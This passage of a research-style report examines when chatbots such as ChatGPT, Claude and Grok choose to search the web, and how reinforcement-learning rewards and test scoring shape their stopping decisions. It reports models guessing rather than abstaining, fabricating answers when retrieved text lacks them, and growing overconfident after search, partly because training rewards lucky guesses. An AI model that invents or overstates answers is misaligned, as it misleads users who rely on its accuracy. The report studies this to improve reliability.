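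Still, a single repeat two days later cannot show why ChatGPT failed to search the first time. By then there was far more coverage, which might have made a search more likely. The difference could also have been chance, since ChatGPT often made different decisions about the same question in Graphite's test.

ChatGPT's denial and the claim that Paul Strand still heads the Tidal Survey were both out of date, and one search would probably have corrected either one.

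### How many queries, and in how many rounds

When ChatGPT does search, it typically sends two or three queries. Nectiv's average was 2.17. (Hospitality.today puts the total at over 2,600 queries, but 31% of 8,500 is also about 2,600, so that number probably counts the prompts that led to a search.)

Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in chatbot answers, has the largest collection of these records. Wells (2026), in *ChatGPT fan-outs have doubled in length in 4 months*, analyzed 20 million of ChatGPT's search queries from October 2025 to January 2026. Across five countries, the number of queries per prompt was 2.4 to 2.8 in the first week and 2.3 to 2.8 in the last, with a dip and then a spike in between. The average query grew from about six words to about twelve.

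Wells thinks ChatGPT was making each query more precise. More precise queries should help when a user's question contains several conditions, because one query can include them all. They would not help with the question about where the head of the Tidal Survey studied, which needs a second round of searching.

Peec AI also compared chatbots in April 2026, using 5 million queries. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity averaged 1.4 queries per prompt, ChatGPT 2.1 and Grok 6.8. Perplexity usually ran a shortened version of the user's question. Grok started with a broad search, then compared brands and searched particular sites such as Reddit, so one question about dashboard cameras could produce five to eight queries.

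Most of these records count queries rather than retrieval rounds, so an average of 2.1 queries could mean one round or two. Peec AI calls all the queries "fan-outs", whether or not ChatGPT sent them together.

Amani and colleagues also counted rounds. In the donated histories, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries in one round, while Claude sent one at a time. Claude's average of 1.80 queries therefore took nearly two rounds, while ChatGPT could have sent its three in one. Through the APIs, only GPT-5.3-chat sent several queries in one round.

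Even when a chatbot searches a second time, it may make little use of the first results. Amani and colleagues traced where the new words in later queries came from. For ChatGPT and Claude, most came from the conversation with the user and very few from the search results. Grok drew on the results more. The method cannot always distinguish words taken from a page from words the model learned in training, but the findings suggest that ChatGPT and Claude often used a second query to rephrase the request, and less often to follow up on what they had just read.

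### Whether the searches improved the answers

The number of searches does not show whether an answer was right, and the marketing studies did not measure accuracy. User votes in Search Arena are not a reliable substitute, because citations can sway them even when they don't support the answer. Miroyan and colleagues found that users preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones.

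Amani and colleagues tried to measure how search affected the quality of answers. They took the messages for which each model had chosen to search and had it answer them again with search turned off. Another AI model then scored both sets of answers for factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Search raised the average score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. It slightly lowered the average, from 3.41 to 3.29, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often.

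Answers for which GPT-5.3-chat chose not to search scored even higher, at 3.97. The model presumably searched for the harder questions, so comparing searched with unsearched answers in ordinary logs would make search look worse than it is.

The scores are weak evidence. Three people rated 30 of the answers for factual accuracy, and they agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The AI judge came within one point of their median rating 67% of the time. The gains for three of the models are large enough to take seriously, but Claude's small loss may mostly reflect how the AI judge tends to score.

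Amani and colleagues also checked individual claims in answers that followed a search. At least 15 to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the search had returned. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that their citations supported. Some of the unsupported claims were surely true, and the lower average does not show how many the model made up. But searching alone did not prevent unsupported claims.

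## Why a model may answer before it has enough evidence

Another round of searching costs money, takes time and may find nothing, so it can make sense for a model to stop before the evidence is complete. Stopping is a mistake when the model overestimates its chance of being right, and it does more harm if training rewarded the model more for guessing than for saying "I don't know".

### When another search is worth the price

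Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, treats gathering evidence as an investment. As *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) explains, another observation is worthwhile only if its expected value is greater than its cost. The same rule fits a chatbot's stopping decision. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer so far is correct, and *p*₁ the probability it can expect after one more retrieval round. If a correct answer is worth *V* and a round costs *c*, in fees and in the user's time, the model should search again only if:

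(*p*₁ − *p*) × *V* > *c*

In the Tidal Survey example, suppose the model has read the press release and still hasn't found where Hanne Brekke studied. If it guesses a university, it has a 20% chance of being right. Another search has a 60% chance of finding the alumni page, which would settle the question. If the search fails, the model can still guess, so searching raises its chance of a correct answer to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If a correct answer earns 100 points and each round of searching deducts 10, the search adds an expected 48 points and deducts 10, so the model should run it.

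Now suppose the model is overconfident and estimates a 90% chance that its guess is right. By that estimate, the search would raise the chance to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, a gain of only 6 points. This is less than the penalty for searching, so the model stops and answers Oslo. It has applied the rule correctly, but to a bad estimate. With these numbers, it will stop whenever its estimate is above about 83%, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

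A model can also stop too soon because it underestimates the chance that a search will succeed. If it put that chance at 10% instead of 60%, the expected gain would be 8 points and it would stop, even if it judged its guess accurately. Repeated failure is a good reason to lower this estimate. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for missing information or pay to ask a person. The value of one more search is its chance of success multiplied by the fee and waiting time that success would save. In one worked case, an agent waiting for a reply should keep searching until five searches have failed.

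The inequality accounts for only one more round, so it can make the model stop too early when a question needs a chain of searches. If the model doesn't yet know who heads the Survey, a search that finds the name Brekke barely improves its guess about a university. The inequality therefore favors skipping that search, even though it makes the second one possible. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which is about when an agent should stop acquiring tools, avoids this with a rule to stop only if stopping now is at least as good as stopping at any later point. If the first search is certain to find the name, the two rounds together deduct 20 points but raise the expected value of the answer from 20 to 68.

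Economists call a version of this the Pandora's Box problem. A person faces closed boxes containing unknown rewards, pays to open each one, and can stop and keep a reward already found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes the classic solution by the economist Martin Weitzman. When all the boxes are alike, the person stops after finding a reward above a certain threshold. At that threshold, the expected improvement from opening another box equals the cost of opening it. This solution assumes that the person knows the odds for each box, whereas a chatbot has to estimate how likely the web is to contain the page it needs.

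A chatbot probably doesn't do any of these calculations. Training gives it a tendency to search or to answer in a given situation, and how closely that tendency matches the rule depends largely on what training rewarded.

### How reinforcement learning teaches a model to search

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a full method for teaching search this way. Each attempt uses iterative retrieval. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information, allow any number of searches, and tell it to answer once it needs no more information. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a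 note that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches the maximum number of actions.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, regardless of how many searches the model ran, how good its queries were or how well the retrieved passages support the answer. Training also adjusts the model's parameters using only the text the model wrote, not the Wikipedia passages it retrieved. When Jin and colleagues included the passages, the average score of their larger model fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

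They trained two small open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on seven sets of questions. The scores for the larger one are the share of exact matches, averaged over the seven sets:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answering with no search | 0.181 |
| Iterative retrieval by instruction, without training | 0.239 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 |
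| Single-pass retrieval | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 | 0.431 |

The number of searches per question also rose during training, although the model was not directly rewarded for searching. Its outputs first became much shorter as it dropped filler words, then longer as it began to search often.

Part of the gain over single-pass retrieval probably came from training on such questions, not from the extra searches. The single-pass system had no such training, and reinforcement learning without any search raised the score from 0.181 to 0.276. A small model also doesn't necessarily make good use of repeated searches. The second row of the table uses the loop of Trivedi and colleagues, who had found that it beat a single retrieval, but here it did worse.

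### Why the same reward can teach needless searching and guessing

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the search penalty *c* in the inequality is zero, so any search with even a slight chance of helping is worth running. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define over-searching as continuing to search when correctness has stopped improving but the resources used keep growing. They note that rewards for the final outcome encourage longer reasoning during training.

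To measure the waste, Xie and colleagues convert searching and reading into an equivalent number of tokens written by the model. Each search call counts as 500 written tokens, and each token the model reads counts as a quarter of a written one. Five searches that each add 2,000 tokens of results would therefore count as 5,000 written tokens, with 2,500 for the calls and 2,500 for the reading.

The reward in Search-R1 also gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". One of the training methods Jin and colleagues used compares the score of each attempt at a question with the average score of several attempts. Say a model makes five attempts at the question about Brekke and never finds the alumni page. In one attempt, it guesses Aberdeen and scores 1. In three, it guesses other universities and scores 0. In the fifth, it says it could not find the answer and also scores 0. The average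 is 0.2, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and the other four answers, including the honest one, less likely.

Over thousands of questions, a model receives some reward for guessing but none for abstaining. Training on this reward gives it no incentive to limit its searches or, once they run out, to report that they failed.

### Rewards that charge for searching

Several research groups have designed rewards that discourage needless searches. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) adds a bonus for correct answers in proportion to the share of the search budget left over:

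(*B*ₜₒₜₐₗ − *B*ᵤₛₑ𝒹) / *B*ₜₒₜₐₗ

With a budget of ten searches, a correct answer earns a bonus of 0.8 after two searches and 0.2 after eight. A wrong answer earns no bonus. But a lucky guess with no searches earns 1.0, which can encourage guessing. The method limits this incentive by giving the bonus less weight on questions the model often gets wrong, so accuracy counts for more where a guess is most likely to fail.

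*SAAS* (2026) applies a penalty for searching, but only to fully correct answers. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, a model that was going to fail a hard question would lose least by giving up without searching. When a question needs no search, every search is penalized. When it does need search, only searches beyond the minimum are penalized, and the method takes the minimum to be the smallest number in any correct attempt at that question. The penalty is then α × max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ), where *N* is the number of searches. With α at 0.1, running four searches when two would do gives a penalty of 0.2. A lucky guess can distort this method too. If one attempt guesses Aberdeen after a single search, the minimum becomes one, and an attempt that runs a second search to find the alumni page is penalized.

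Another approach judges the search step by step. In *AutoSearch* (2026), the model writes a provisional answer after every retrieval, and the reward favours stopping at the first round where that answer is correct. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) also addresses stopping too early. During training, a program scores how useful each set of results is. After several useless sets in a row, it inserts an instruction to stop searching. If the model tries to finish while its searches are still finding useful material, the program can insert an instruction to continue for one more step.

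The first three of these methods can calculate the reward only when the correct answer is known. They can teach a model to search less on questions that have answers, but not what to do when no search will find an answer.

### Why test scores reward guessing

Companies compare models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, as Search-R1's reward does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still make things up. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI.

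Their argument begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model has no pattern from which to learn facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues calculate that the model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions after pretraining. Brekke's degree, which appears on one alumni page, is such a fact. Later training could teach the model to say when it lacks an answer, but models lose marks for doing so on the tests that companies use to choose between them.

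In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each know 60 of the answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model guesses whenever it is unsure, so on average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second abstains when it is unsure, so it gets 60 right and none wrong. The first model therefore has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 70% compared with 60%. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would score 40 and the second 60.

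Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then pays only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 75% a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and a model that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

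Search does not remove the incentive to guess, as they point out, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails. A penalty for errors would also change when a search is worthwhile. Suppose the overconfident model that gave its guess a 90% chance of being right loses 100 points for a wrong answer. By its own estimate, the guess is now worth 90 − 10 = 80 points. Another search raises the expected value to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 points. That gain of 12 points exceeds the 10 points deducted for searching, so even this model would run the search.

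A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a method for reducing errors, using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a company that wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would have reason not to use the method.

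The same experiment gives the best reason to doubt that scoring is the whole explanation. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that they would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points for a mistake, all four still scored below zero without the extra method, and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They answered too often despite being told the penalty, which suggests that they misjudged their chances of being right, and a new scoring rule doesn't by itself correct that. Scoring alone also can't explain the large differences between companies' models, because the companies compete on many of the same tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in October and November 2026 that with search off, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

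Kalai and colleagues have a fair answer to the first point, which is that these models had already been trained to favour accuracy, and a sentence in the prompt is unlikely to undo that. The models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. A better test is to change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this by giving models credit for saying "I don't know". A moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training incentives therefore affect guessing, though nobody has shown how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from them.

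### What models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer

The closest evidence on whether thin search results lead models to invent answers comes from experiments by researchers at Google and two American universities. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. A follow-up by two of the researchers, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room number that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code, 404. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains what the error means and why it occurs is insufficient, even though it is on the right topic.

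Text can be sufficient even if it is wrong. The old staff page that names Paul Strand, for example, would count as sufficient because it contains a plausible answer. The press release would be insufficient for the question about Brekke's education.

People labelled 115 question-and-text pairs. Joren and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the same pairs. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, so the team used it to label about 1,450 more pairs from three public test sets. Another model marked each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention.

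The hand-labelled pairs give the cleanest results, because they don't depend on the automatic labels for sufficiency:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
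| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

When the text did not contain the answer, all five models abstained at least half the time but gave wrong answers in 15% to 40% of cases. Missing evidence made a very large difference for Claude and almost none for GPT-4o. Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient text, so each of GPT-4o's two percentages represents just eight wrong answers.

On the larger test sets, leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer or a missing link in training, and sometimes the question offered only two choices. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, and the share of correct answers among the questions answered rose by 2 to 10%. They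 also suggested using the label to decide whether to retrieve more text or stop searching.

### Comparing insufficient text with no text

Models abstained less often with retrieved text than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that even unhelpful text may make a model more confident.

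However, abstaining less often is not a fault if the text contains the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of them. Correct answers may therefore have replaced many of the abstentions.

Wrong answers are a better measure. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The first figure covers every question, while the second covers only those for which retrieval fell short, which may be harder. But this difference can't explain the whole rise. FreshQA was the test set with the smallest share of questions with insufficient text, at 22.6%. Even if all of Gemma's errors without text had fallen in a group that small, its error rate there would have been about 45%, still well below 66.1%. Insufficient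 text therefore seems to have been worse than no text, at least for this model.

This pattern did not hold for every model when sufficient and insufficient cases were combined. Retrieved text reduced the wrong answers of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 63.6% to 59.4% on one test set and from 60.4% to 44.2% on another. Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral to abstain by replacing a fifth of its training answers with "I don't know". On the first test set, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose to about 75%. Training on examples is different from changing the reward, but the result shows that abstention can be hard to teach.

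These experiments show that a model may invent an answer when the text it is given doesn't contain one. Because the researchers chose the text in advance and the models could not search again, the experiments don't show whether another search would have prevented this. They also can't distinguish a search that stopped too early from a long one that found nothing. Some of the wrong answers may have been misreadings of the text rather than inventions.

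### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Google experiments date from 2024. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) also describes models that make up answers when the context is insufficient, but it tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro. Xie and colleagues tested several newer models, including o4-mini and Kimi K2, and found that search made models less likely, on average, to decline to answer unanswerable questions.

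*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked newer open models about people and things that did not appear in the documents they had been given. Most models fabricated more answers as the documents grew longer. The fabrication rate of GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, while that of Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 40.9% with 32,000 tokens of text to 15.2% with 200,000. Models may therefore fabricate answers even when they have a lot of text to read.

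Instructions can also make a model much less likely to answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model abstained in all 147 runs when it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the text. The test covered only one model, and irrelevant passages are probably easier to reject than a press release that names the right person but leaves out one detail. The instruction can also stop the model from giving correct answers it learned in training. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six points more than with ordinary search results. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from training, but when the retrieved text didn't address the question, it replied that it did not have enough information.

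## Short factual questions answered with no search, one or two

In the Google experiments, researchers chose the text and the models could not search. In *Look It Up*, Kale let models search for themselves, up to twice per question. The August 2026 version covers GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports their accuracy separately for answers after zero, one and two searches.

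### Two sets of questions

Kale started from 1,248 questions about facts tied to a date, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Kale then removed duplicates, ambiguous questions and any that needed more than one lookup, which left 783. All concern facts from before February 2025, so the models could have learned the answers in training.

Some of these became questions about the present, so "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" turned into "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" Kale kept 288 whose answers had changed after the training cutoff. "Who currently heads the National Tidal Survey?" would fit this set, because a model that relies on training will name Paul Strand, and one good search will find Hanne Brekke. Unlike the question about Brekke's degree, none of the 288 should need a chain of searches.

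The instructions did not tell the models to search. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched an accepted wording, so "I don't know" counted as wrong. It also did not distinguish invented answers from outdated ones, so these error rates are a poor measure of how often the models made things up.

### Results on the questions whose answers had changed

The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the 288 questions, and none answered more than 72% correctly. GPT-5's results were:

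| Searches | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0% |
| One | 178 | 81.1% |
| Two | 87 | 69.2% |

These rows total about 205 correct answers, or 71%, and about 83 wrong ones. GPT-5 answered 23 questions without searching, which were 8% of the set but account for about 28% of its errors. GPT-5-mini answered 36 questions without searching, and these account for about 39% of its errors.

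The answers to these questions had changed since training, so a model that didn't search had almost no chance of being right, as when ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro. But most of GPT-5's errors came after it had searched. It was right about 77% of the time when it searched, so doing equally well on the 23 questions where it didn't search would have raised its overall accuracy only from 71% to 77%.

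These rates may also overstate how often chatbots search when people word questions as they normally do. Kale's rewritten questions use words such as "currently" and "as of now", which hint that the answer may have changed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured the effect of such hints using 200 multiple-choice questions drawn from two days of news in November 2025. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions that contained a hint about time, such as a year or the word "recent", and on 82% of those that did not. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, respectively. Both models searched on only 1% of another 200 questions, which asked about widely known facts.

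Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted the questions by these hints after the experiment, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Their study does show that a model can indicate that it lacks an answer and still not search. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It was right on 38 of the 39 questions where it searched, but on the 152 where it didn't, it chose "not enough information" 90 times.

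Newer models probably do better than the four that Kale tested. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, was right on 93.5% of short questions about facts that had changed since its training. That figure excludes abstentions, and the prompts stated the date, so part of the difference comes from the method.

### Why accuracy was lower after two searches

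GPT-5 was right 81.1% of the time after one search and 69.2% after two. GPT-5, not Kale, chose which questions got a second search, and it presumably searched again when the first results had not settled the question. The 87 questions in the bottom row are therefore likely to be harder than the 178 above them. Because of this selection effect, the lower accuracy does not show that the second search made GPT-5's answers worse.

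Kale's table doesn't show whether the second search helped or hurt GPT-5, which got about 60 of the 87 questions right. If it would have got 26 right after only the first search, the second added about 34 correct answers and raised its overall accuracy from 59% to 71%. If it would have got 70 right, the second search left it with about ten fewer correct answers.

The 12-point gap is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the questions are treated as a random sample. There is even less data for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the paper's first version, from November 2025, Haiku's accuracy fell steeply after a second search, but it ran a second search on only eight questions.

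*DeepStress* (2026) supports the idea that poor results cause more searching. When the researchers made the retrieved documents worse, agents built on GPT models generally searched more, especially at high reasoning effort. Most of the specialised open models, however, barely changed how much they searched.

Comparing different models on the same question still doesn't show whether long searches cause wrong answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on 830 hard questions in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. When some models got a question right and others got it wrong, the correct ones had run 14 fewer searches on average but had found far more of the documents needed to answer it. A model can stop once it finds the evidence, so models that keep missing it search for longer. Liu and colleagues therefore treat long searches as a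 symptom of failure at least as much as a cause.

In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research tasks, the systems that searched more were more accurate. GPT-5.1-search averaged fewer than two searches per question and did poorly, while deep research systems searched much more and did best. But these systems differ in many other ways, so the extra searches may not explain their higher accuracy.

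*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a third pattern when models forecast the outcomes of events traded on a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when it ran four to seven searches, worst with one to three, and progressively less well beyond seven. Lee and colleagues warn that the model chose how many searches to run, so the number may reflect how hard the question was. Taken at face value, the three patterns conflict, because extra searches do harm in one, help in another, and help only up to seven in this one.

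A fair test of whether a second search improves accuracy would randomly allow or block that search each time the model tried to run one. When blocked, the model would have to answer from what it had. Because the groups would be random, any difference in accuracy beyond random variation would come from the second search. A simpler test would run every question with a cap of one search and again with a cap of two, as experiments that vary the cap do. Each question should be run several times, since a model can search differently on each attempt.

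Neither design would show whether the model stops too early on questions where it never requests a second search. To test this, researchers would have to make it search again on a random half of those questions.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) used this kind of assignment for a different setting, the number of results per search. Two models answered the same 100 questions with five results per search and with 20, always with a misleading hint in the prompt. With 20 results, the share of key documents the models found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points in either direction. The models could change their later queries in response, so the experiment measures the whole effect of the setting, not the effect of an extra search.

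### Why searches failed

About 60 of GPT-5's wrong answers came after at least one search. To find out what went wrong in such cases, two master's students read samples of failed answers along with the queries and results, and assigned each to the earliest fault that explained it. Kale gives an example of each kind:

- The query left something out. Asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO" and answered Renata Avila. The answer for 2016 was Pavel Richter.
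- The source was poor. The model searched for Mozambique's president in 1996, which was a sound query, but took the name Samora Machel from a newspaper article published in 1975. The right answer was Joaquim Chissano.
- The model misused good evidence. Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answered Tokyo and cited Wikipedia's list of host cities, which includes Paris for 2024.

Kale concludes that queries and the choice of sources limit accuracy more than model size does. The exact shares are doubtful because the students reportedly examined 75 failed searches per model from the set of 288, but GPT-5 had only about 60 failures.

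In a larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting. Here too, most errors (over 70%) came from retrieving the wrong source or nothing relevant. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, but multiple choice makes the questions easier. In a separate check, the best systems lost 11 to 13% when they had to answer without options.

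The events in that study were new, so the chatbots had no older answer to give instead. A model asked who runs a company may have learned the previous chief executive's name in training, and may give that name even when opening a search result would show the right one. In one case, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but the model searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing PayPal's own site.

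Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched. Walters and colleagues tested seven model setups on the same saved search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. Here too, the models chose whether to open and cite pages, so the difference could reflect which questions were easy for them.

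Walters and colleagues therefore put the relevant page directly into the prompt and asked models to check outdated claims about which club an athlete played for. When Gemma-4-31b had to find the page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 claims. It opened no page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. The small model qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

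To see why, Walters and colleagues looked at how support for the old and new clubs changed across each model's layers. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly with the right page in its prompt, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The new information had affected the model's processing, but the model still gave the old answer. Another search would have returned the same fact, so it might not have changed the result.

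### Built-in search compared with a Google pipeline

Kale also tested a simple pipeline, separate from the models' own search tools, that always searched Google and gave the results to the model. Accuracy was 85% to 91%, compared with no more than 72% for built-in search.

The pipeline changed two things at once, which weakens the evidence against letting a model decide when to search. It searched for every question, and it replaced the companies' search engines with Google. GPT-5 was right only about 77% of the time even when it searched, which suggests that the search decision explains only part of the gap.

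Google may also have had an advantage on these questions. In the first version of the paper, Kale says a question stayed in the set only if a simple search put the current answer in Google's first one or two results. A better comparison would also force the built-in tools to search every time and let the models decide when to use Google. Testing all four combinations would show how much of the difference came from the search tool and how much from forcing a search.

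### Tables that disagree

Several of the tables in the August 2026 version contradict one another, mostly those for the 783 older questions:

- For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the accuracy figures for no search, one and two cannot produce the overall accuracy stated for the 783.
- The same two models have different numbers of searches in the cost table.
- The tables showing which of their answers search corrected or spoiled do not fit their stated accuracy without search.
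- GPT-5's shares for the causes of failure on the 288 add up to more than 100%.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6's rows on the 288 give an accuracy of about 62%, but the stated figure is 66.2%.

The first version had a similar problem with GPT-5-mini. It gave the model's accuracy without search as 52.3%, but its table of changed answers implies at most 44%. The table covers 681 questions, of which the model got 243 right without search, and it would reach 44% only if it also got all 102 remaining questions right.

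No corrected version had appeared by early December 2026. GPT-5's three rows on the 288 questions do add up and match the stated limit of 72%, so they are the most reliable part of the study. The figures on the 783 questions are useful mainly for the general finding that search helped. In the first version, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52.3% to 84.6% and Haiku's from 41.4% to 74.7%. The numbers in Haiku's table of changed answers are at least possible. Haiku searched on 607 questions, which turned 246 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones.

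### Confidence after a search

For the 783 questions, Kale also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

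In the first version, turning search on raised this error from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident even when it doesn't find the answer.

Overconfidence alone cannot explain these numbers. GPT-5-mini answered 84.6% of the questions correctly with search on. If it had claimed complete certainty every time, its calibration error would have been 1 − 0.846 = 0.154, the maximum possible from overconfidence. The reported error is 0.27, so either the model often gave low confidence to right answers or the calculation is wrong. The August version has the same problem for all four models.

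*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports tests of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, without search, with search, and with search after Search-R1-style reinforcement learning. It compares the model's confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three setups, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the result. On one set of questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.879 without search to 0.901 with search and 0.948 after training. On a second set, it rose from 0.859 to 0.911 and then 0.967.

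When Xuan and colleagues gave the model a tool for running code and tested it on mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell, and fell further after training. So training alone seems not to make a model more confident whatever tool it uses. They suggest that code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake, while search returns a lot of text that may look like support. They tested only one very small model, so the effect may be weaker in the models behind current chatbots.

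Larger models that search the web are also overconfident, though their more confident answers tend to be right more often. In *BrowseConf* (2025), models answered difficult research questions and gave their confidence in each answer. Answers given with 90 to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. Those below 70% were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer. An operator could therefore have a model search again when its confidence is low.

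One result seems to contradict this. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at assigning the correct level of confidence to scientific statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. However, that task tests whether a model can find out how well established a claim is, not whether it knows when its own answer is wrong.

If a model's stated confidence reflects what it uses to decide when to stop searching, the rise in confidence that Xuan and colleagues measured would make it stop sooner, like the overconfident model that answered "Oslo".

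## What changes when a model may search more

Researchers can avoid the selection effect in Kale's results by setting the search cap themselves. In experiments that do this, models do much better on very hard questions when they may search dozens of times. But some models, when allowed more searches, become more likely to give an answer to questions that have none.

### Raising the cap when half the questions have no answer

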